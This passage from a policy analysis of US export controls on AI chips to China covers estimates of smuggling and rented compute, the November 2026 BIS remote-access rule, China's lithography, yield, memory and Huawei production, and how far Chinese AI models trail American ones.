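Newer allegations suggest that the list behind Epoch AI's model was incomplete. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. The alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, but the case isn't on Epoch AI's list from April. The Information, a technology news outlet, has made a far larger claim, that a network including Megaspeed helped move around 240,000 chips into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's figures. Bloomberg put Megaspeed's imports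 at about 136,000 chips and found that the missing ones were mostly Blackwells, while The Information described H100s, H200s and some A100s. Other companies in the alleged network could explain the difference, but until somebody shows that they do, the claim is a poor basis for raising the estimate.

### What location checks could add

CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. One way is for a server at a known location to send the chip a signed message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 5-millisecond round trip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. CNAS thinks BIS could use its existing powers to make periodic proofs a condition of future export licences.

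Such checks would help most with the number Epoch AI had to guess. If BIS knew which chips had stopped responding, it could estimate losses directly and trace each missing chip to the exporter and customer who handled it. Enforcement now relies heavily on auditors who compare documents with destinations. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how false paperwork and staged inspections can defeat these audits. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would require location checks, and the bill advanced in March 2026.

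The checks have limits. A chip that stops sending signals may be broken or switched off, so an investigator still has to find out what happened to it. The checks don't cover chips already in China unless their owners install the software. And a chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese customer used it all day.

### Why renting was treated as lawful

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing power ships none of these to its customer. BIS had therefore advised that such services fell outside its regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether a chip in a Malaysian data centre was "for" the Chinese firm renting it. Most of the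 industry assumed it was not. Nvidia let its cloud partners do up to 49 per cent of their business with Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times.

Companies built large data centres in Southeast Asia. Industry sources told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Training abroad was legal but could take a lot of work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 4.8 petabytes of training data on 60 drives, after several months of preparation.

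Estimates of how much compute Chinese firms rent vary even more than estimates of smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The high end is the cloud capacity that would be left after American laboratories had taken theirs, so it is the most Chinese firms could rent and isn't evidence that they rent that much. The low end is based on reported deals and is closer to the truth, according to the analysis. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million is also near the low end.

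It is less clear whether this compute is as useful as chips at home. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese firms could use it for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. A reader replied that distance should hardly matter for training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about distance when a single data centre does the whole job, because the constant traffic between chips stays inside the building and the customer in China only has to send instructions and collect the model. Distance becomes a problem when no single site is big enough. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* asks whether better methods of distributed training will let developers combine enough scattered capacity to train a frontier model.

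By May 2026 the House of Representatives had twice passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to rented compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment, industry groups and foreign governments objected to giving the US government such broad authority over a service that crosses borders. BIS then acted before the bill became law.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule restricts rental by restricting the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled AI chip now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, or in one of the other countries under an American arms embargo. The condition also covers firms whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as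 12 million aggregate Total Processing Performance (TPP). An H100 scores about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That threshold is about 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, or only three racks of Nvidia's fastest 2025 chips. The few thousand H800s that DeepSeek reportedly used would far exceed it, so it is well below what a leading Chinese developer needs for training. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share work, so a developer that pooled several small sites for one training run would probably bring them all under the rule. Chinese firms can still rent smaller amounts, which are useful mainly for running models and for experiments.

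The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. An operator that starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold needs BIS's permission, even if it had no part in the original export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must also check how a data centre vets its customers, and that BIS treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, but companies must report using the exemption, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The exemption could be substantial for Chinese internet companies.

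To deal with smuggling, BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is. A shipment is exempt if the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the seller reports it. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Malaysia's government told local data centres to comply. Singapore says it does not enforce unilateral American controls, though it will prosecute fraud under its own laws.

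Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Until then, nobody can tell how much rented compute China will lose, because that depends on how many licences BIS grants and whether operators who already have their chips take the threat seriously.

The most contested part of the rule is BIS's position, which it now maintains, that serving Chinese tenants from third countries was already illegal because the 2023 phrase "for an entity" covered it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is sceptical and points out that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims "contestable". WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed a new statute to control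 rental.

The lawyers have the stronger argument on fair warning. BIS published guidance placing computing services outside its rules, then backed a bill to bring them inside, which gave data centres good reason to believe that rental was legal. A court could still read "for an entity" broadly, and operators who served Chinese customers after October 2023 now face some risk of penalties. BIS has a stronger case for restricting future exports, because it has long controlled goods according to their use. Its authority over chips that left the United States years ago and now merely serve a different customer looks weaker.

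### Whether leaks defeat the controls

In 2026 Chinese firms sought licences for 3.4 million chips, each roughly equal to an H100, which they should have had little reason to do if leaks had made the controls pointless. If those applications are taken as a crude measure of unmet demand, China was short of about 3.4 million H100 equivalents after smuggling and rental, and would have been short of about 4.9 million without them. Smuggling and rental would then have made up about 30 per cent of the shortfall, or about 43 per cent using the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling. If the applications overstate demand, the leaks made up a larger share, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the controls not to matter. It would be that wrong if rental were near the 9 million ceiling, and there is no sign of that.

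Losses through smuggling are also likely to last longer than losses through rental. A smuggled chip stays in China for its working life, whereas a rented one remains in a country that the United States may still be able to pressure. If the November rule works, the United States could reverse some of the rental losses within a few months.

Defenders of the controls argue that even leaky rules are worth having because they make compute expensive and hard to get. Reported deals support the claim about price. In one, a Chinese buyer paid $103 million for servers with a list value of about $50 million, and in another, the buyer paid $230 million for servers worth $180 million. Epoch AI puts the usual resale price at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and at the top of that range a fixed budget buys half as many chips. Buyers accepted such terms because they had few good alternatives. CNAS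 found that only two of 22 notable Chinese models with known training hardware had used Chinese chips.

The premium has varied, however. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests there was no severe shortage at the time. By October 2026 the price of an H200 server in mainland China had tripled within a year. The controls seem to have raised costs modestly in 2024 and much more two years later, after demand had grown and Beijing had also begun restricting imports.

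The evidence that smuggling leaves developers with smaller clusters is mixed. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the largest broker deal on Epoch AI's list is for 4,800, while the biggest training runs use tens of thousands. But if prosecutors are right about the Supermicro servers, a single channel moved tens of thousands of chips. Developers who rent abroad can also use someone else's large cluster. Buyers of smuggled chips presumably find it harder to get repairs and technical help from the manufacturer, though this is much less well documented than the price they pay.

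## Controls on chipmaking tools and memory, and China's own chips

By ChinaTalk's count, chips from Chinese designers supply about 900,000 H100e, roughly a third of the compute available to Chinese developers. Buyers in China need no American licence for these chips, so the United States tries to limit the number and quality China can make by withholding machines and parts. The production chain runs from design through lithography, yield, memory and packaging to software, and the controls are much tighter at some steps than at others.

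### Design, and the factory behind it

Chinese firms can design AI chips. Huawei leads, and CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) places Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin behind it. American suppliers have needed a licence to sell design tools to Huawei since 2019, when it went on the Entity List. Since August 2022, the United States has also controlled design software for chips with the newest type of transistor, called gate-all-around. In 2025 it restricted sales of design software to China more generally, but soon lifted that restriction. The harder problem for Chinese designers is finding a foundry, a contract factory that makes chips from their designs, because the controls stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for them.

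Huawei got around this for a while. In a September 2026 study of whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia, Epoch AI reports that the company obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another firm, Sophgo. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) cite an estimate that Huawei obtained over 2 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic. TSMC has stopped supplying Sophgo and says it complied with the rules. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found TSMC logic and Korean memory. Much of the compute that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese therefore came partly from foreign factories and is poor evidence of what China can make alone.

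### Lithography without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line it can print in a dense pattern is roughly:

line width = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (how wide a cone of light the lens can focus), and k is a process factor that engineers cannot reduce below about 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and a standard EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometres.

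"7-nanometre" and "5-nanometre" are names for chip generations, not measurements, but the densest wiring in both is finer than 36 nanometres. A factory with only DUV machines has to split each dense pattern into several coarser ones and print them in turn, with each set of lines falling in the gaps left by the others. According to SemiWiki, such a pattern in the 5-nanometre generation needs at least four exposures with DUV, compared with one or two with EUV. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds coating and etching steps, so the factory finishes fewer wafers a month. Each exposure must also line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, or the chip may not work.

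In 2023 the Netherlands, which already blocked sales of EUV machines to China, also blocked sales of the best DUV machines. Chinese firms kept buying the DUV machines they still could, spending more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that the stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more.

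Those machines need maintenance. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would try to stop them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, which use a film of water, anywhere in China. Licences to service equipment at SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei would be refused by default. In early December 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill.

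A servicing ban could do more than another sales ban because it would affect the machines China has already stockpiled. But it could also backfire. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that the abandoned machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

The Chinese company Aishengna has begun producing immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It plans to make five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025 (Herald Business' *China begins producing DUV lithography machines, sending semiconductor equipment stocks tumbling*). Aishengna's machines perform worse than ASML's and reportedly still need some Japanese parts. Even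 so, 20 machines a year would make a future sales ban somewhat less effective.

China is further from producing its own EUV machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. CEIAS thinks such prototypes are most likely far from reliable tools, and Epoch AI doesn't expect production machines until after 2030.

### What is known about SMIC's yield

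Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, with D defects per square millimetre, the yield of a chip with area A is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Defects therefore reduce yield most for large chips. In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would have a yield of 12 per cent.

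Huawei has responded by making its AI dies smaller. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, this would raise the yield per die from about 18 to 35 per cent, but each chip has less silicon to compute with.

The most widely quoted figures for SMIC, repeated by Asia Society, are that its 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield. They appear to come from a Financial Times report that cited three people connected to Chinese chip designers, but they have changed in the retelling. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, those people said that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for both its 5- and 7-nanometre processes,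 and the low yield was for 7 nanometres. An analyst at Kiwoom Securities, a Korean broker, made a similar yield estimate for 5 nanometres. By March 2025, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) was repeating a report that applied both figures to 5 nanometres and described the first as a cost rather than a price.

Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so a customer who pays 1.4 to 1.5 times as much for a wafer with a third as many working chips pays 4.2 to 4.5 times as much for each working chip. If the state is also covering some of SMIC's losses, the true cost of each chip is higher than what the customer pays.

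Other yield estimates do not depend on that report. Asia Times cited engineers who expected 50 per cent at 7 nanometres and 30 to 40 per cent at 5. Lapedus, in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who estimated 36 per cent for a phone chip on a 5-nanometre-class process and 15 per cent for a large AI chip. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that making advanced chips with DUV yields about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. Although these are all outsiders' estimates, they make it plausible that the yield for AI chips on the newer process is a third of TSMC's, even though the original sources for that figure were talking about the older process.

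TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre AI chips. Yet Epoch AI says Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip is made on N+3 and estimates that Huawei will make about a million of them in 2026. Smaller dies probably explain part of the discrepancy, and a buyer who cares more about supply than price may explain the rest.

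SMIC's chips have low transistor density as well as poor yield. Its N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's 2026 chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only 20 per cent.

### Memory

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by thinning ordinary memory dies, stacking them and connecting them through vertical copper-filled holes. The United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024. Chinese firms had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last months of that year, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining share in 2026. The controls therefore took well over a year to have much effect on production.

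China's main replacement supplier is CXMT, a memory maker in Hefei. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They expect about 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The slow start reflects profit margins as well as skill. Ordinary memory is so scarce worldwide that it earns higher margins than HBM, and it brought in about 99 per cent of CXMT's revenue in 2025. Wang and colleagues assume that Beijing will push the company to make more HBM anyway.

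Huawei has also adapted its chip designs to the HBM shortage. One version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, probably uses slower memory similar to that in phones. Its memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C's, so Huawei sells it for the first stage of answering a prompt, when the chip processes the text and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Huawei is keeping its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

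### Packaging and software

In packaging, a factory joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a base with very fine wiring. Chinese companies have decades of experience in assembling chips, and they can import most of the tools they need. Huawei hopes to use this experience to make up for its lack of EUV by stacking one layer of logic on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI finds that the controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. They do cover some etching and filling tools that Huawei would need to stack three or more.

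LogicFolding is due in Huawei's phones in 2026, and the company reports that it fits 54 per cent more transistors into the same area. It will not reach AI chips until 2030, because large, hot chips are much harder to stack than small, cool ones. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own logic in 2028, using a far denser process.

Software is the last step, and China's is behind mostly because it is newer. Nvidia released CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, more than a decade before Huawei released its equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN poorly documented and prone to crashes. Huawei sends its own engineers to help large customers. It also partly compensates for its weak chips by linking 384 of them into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

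### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million, and its chips are on average much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output will be the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

The memory in those chips shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign supplies. The last column below converts Epoch AI's chip counts into computing power, using each chip model's rated speed.

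| Memory source | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Korean stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's best-known forecast is that Huawei's output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. The 4 per cent for 2026 also counts chips with foreign HBM or the slower memory that went into half of Huawei's chips that year, so the two figures do not show a decline. Huawei's share from chips with Chinese HBM alone would rise from about 0.5 per cent in 2026 to 1 per cent in 2028.

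Epoch AI breaks this gap down into how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it builds for each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls from 73-fold to 11-fold as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold because its chips improve faster. More Chinese memory will therefore help Huawei less than the memory figures alone suggest.

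Smuggling would not close the gap either. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

The forecast depends on guesses about CXMT's factories and an Nvidia chip that does not exist yet, but Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the extremes of its ranges. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory speed, which often matters more for running models, with 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is too pessimistic about Huawei when it argues that even a hundredfold rise in production by 2027 would not bring the company to half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei is 88 million H100e, nearly four times what Nvidia will make in 2026. CFR's claim could hold only from a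 much lower starting point, such as Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which relies on satellite images and company statements, puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e in August 2026. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI. It expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters in 18 months, while the compute sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. A single site cannot represent the whole country, but Horinger is weak evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency because it runs on the 910B and 910C, the models that used TSMC dies.

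### Did the controls create the competitor?

Critics reply that these figures reflect a temporary stage. They argue that the controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had always lacked, and that this protected industry will eventually overcome the restrictions.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have strengthened China's push to replace foreign chip technology with its own. Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014, but before the controls Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025. The broker Bernstein gives lower figures but also shows a rise, from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

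Export controls could plausibly help Chinese toolmakers by giving chipmakers a reason to buy from them. A chipmaker that bought an unproven Chinese machine used to risk its yield for little benefit, but buying foreign machines also became risky once Washington could cut off the supplier at any time. Toolmakers need customers who run their machines in production and report what goes wrong. Epoch AI sees the same possibility in software, where developers who have to use Huawei's chips would expose faults in its CANN software and help Huawei fix them.

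The change in AI chips looks even larger. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share has fallen below 60 per cent and that Chinese makers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips. TrendForce (2026) expects domestic products to take nearly 90 per cent of the high-end market in 2026.

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before them. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan the following year, while the American controls on chips only took shape after 2019. CXMT fits this account, since the Hefei city government launched it in 2016, paid for about 80 per cent of the first phase and kept funding it through nearly a decade of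 losses. Asia Society adds that the controls pushed Chinese firms onto worse hardware at a critical time, when AI was growing explosively, and that the controls were meant to cause this friction.

FDD's dates show that Beijing wanted a domestic industry all along, but CSIS's figures suggest that for years Chinese companies mostly did not want to buy from it. CSIS is therefore probably right that the controls sped up the switch to domestic suppliers. But it acknowledges that the gains in tools probably came mainly from equipment for older kinds of chips. Beijing also contributed a lot to the jump in AI chips by holding up imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them.

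Chinese chipmakers' financial success is weaker evidence than it seems that China can overcome its compute shortage. Semafor cites a 2,850 per cent rise in their first-half profits in 2026, and CXMT's 466 per cent gain on its first day of trading, as signs that China can. Wang and colleagues attribute CXMT's boom mainly to the worldwide memory shortage. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped 11 per cent more memory than in the previous quarter, almost none of it HBM, at prices 57 per cent higher.

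### Market share and quantity

Chinese chipmakers can gain share in their home market while China is still short of chips. For example, a country might buy 80 units of compute from abroad and make 20. If a control then cut imports to 5 and domestic output rose to 45, the domestic share would rise from 20 to 90 per cent, but the country would get half as much new compute as before. The control would still have caused delay, even though domestic suppliers had grown.

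China seems to be in this position in 2026, although its total supply has grown. TrendForce, which made the 90 per cent forecast, also finds in *2026 China AI Chip Industry* that China's access to advanced manufacturing, HBM and packaging remains severely constrained and that the gap between its demand for compute and its supply keeps widening.

Settling the argument would require knowing how much compute China makes each year with its own logic dies and its own memory. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce just under 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028. It assumes that Huawei will get about two-thirds of that HBM, so if other Chinese designers used the rest equally well, the national total would be about 1.5 million.

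Domestic chips would have to meet a much larger demand, which can be roughly measured by the licence applications for 3.4 million chips in 2026. If that demand grows as fast as worldwide sales of AI compute, it will reach about 21 million H100e in 2028. Chinese production near that level would mean that the controls had helped to create a competitor able to do without American chips. Production of 1 or 2 million H100e would mean that the controls were still withholding far more compute than they had prompted China to make. Production of 5 to 10 million would mean that the controls were still delaying China, but would not do so for much longer.

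Critics could be wrong about 2028 but right about later years. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. The earliest sign of such a rise would be CXMT's HBM production, because an AI chip is finished about five months after its memory wafers enter the factory. If CXMT is making well over 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027, with good yields, the forecasts for Huawei are too low.

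## What less compute does to AI models

Even counting smuggled, rented and domestically made chips, the United States has several times as much AI compute as China. A simple formula can be used to estimate how many months of delay such a shortage causes. Several organisations have measured how many months Chinese models trail American ones, so this estimate can be checked.

### Converting a shortage into months

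Suppose effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, grows by a factor of g each year at the frontier, and a second developer has only 1/R as much as the leader. The second developer is then where the leader was before its last R-fold increase, and the delay in years is:

delay = ln R / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If leading developers' physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, g is 5 × 3 = 15. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is then 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years behind, or about 10 months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, g is 30 and the same developer is about 8 months behind.

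| Compute deficit (R) | Delay if g = 15 | Delay if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 2 months |
| 3 times | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 12 months | 10 months |

Delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's, so even large deficits produce modest delays. If the ratio stays fixed, so does the delay. A developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays 10 months behind, however many chips both add.

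The delay gets longer only if the second developer's compute grows more slowly than the first's. Suppose two developers start level, and one increases its compute fivefold each year while the other increases its compute threefold. After three years the first has 4.6 times as much compute, or (5/3)³, and the second is about 7 months behind. The second then falls a little over 2 months further behind each year. Export controls that hold China's share of compute steady would therefore preserve an American lead without lengthening it.

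### What the formula assumes

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, on average, over 12 years. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, close to the 3 used above. The present rate may be higher, but doubling it would shorten the delay caused by a tenfold compute deficit by only 2 months.

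Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek used about a fifth of that to train V3.2, released in December 2025, yet V3.2 scores 20 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Some of the improvement comes from letting V3.2 reason at length before it answers, which moves part of the computation from training to use.

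The formula also assumes that knowledge spreads freely, so that both sides have equally good algorithms. If American laboratories keep their best methods secret, the delay will be longer than predicted. To cancel a tenfold deficit in compute, Chinese developers would need algorithms ten times as efficient as the American ones, and would have to stop Americans from copying them, yet DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. This is a problem for the most common argument against the controls, which is that efficient models make huge stocks of chips unnecessary. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek's success in early 2025 encouraged people who hold this view.

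A harder problem is whether finding better algorithms itself takes compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) explains that if new algorithms need a matching increase in compute, export controls on chips could slow AI considerably, but if they don't, the controls may achieve much less than their designers expect. If a restricted developer always has a tenth of the leader's chips, and its algorithms improve by a factor of 2 each year while the leader's improve by a factor of 3, the formula gives a delay that grows by nearly 2 months a year. Published research would offset some of this growth.

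The last assumption is that both sides use their compute equally well. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much training work, because large Huawei clusters lose more time to communication and failures. Rated speed therefore overstates the relative training performance of Chinese chips by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Since these chips supply only about a third of China's compute, the correction adds less than a month to the predicted delay. It would add more for a developer that had to train on Huawei chips alone.

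### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The lag is the time between an American model first reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the leading closed models on average. The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. The estimate looks a little low. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The two methods give different results partly because scores rise in jumps. When Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2.6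 on 20 April, it scored 6 points less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points.

Government testers have run their own evaluations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

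p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates model ability and task difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compares each model's ability with its release date. V4 Pro scored 800 on this ability scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to general ability, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, though the private tests may also measure skills DeepSeek had worked on less.

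CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so a check from outside the American government is useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of hacking skills only. The table shows its results beside the others. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

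| Chinese or open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023–25 | Epoch index | 7 on average |
| Best open-weight models, 2026 | Epoch index | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | US tests, five fields | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | UK tests, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | UK tests, long simulated attacks | over 7 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US tests, overall | 6 |
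| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US tests, hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK tests, hacking | 4 to 7 |

The gap in hacking skills had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for the open models of early and mid-2025. AISI warns that its results do not apply to other abilities, or predict whether open models will match the large jump American models made in April 2026.

The evidence on Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, is mixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. K3 also came third on an independent index, behind two American models. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results. In a test of exploiting known flaws in browser software, K3 never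 gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment was preliminary and did not include an estimate of K3's lag in months.

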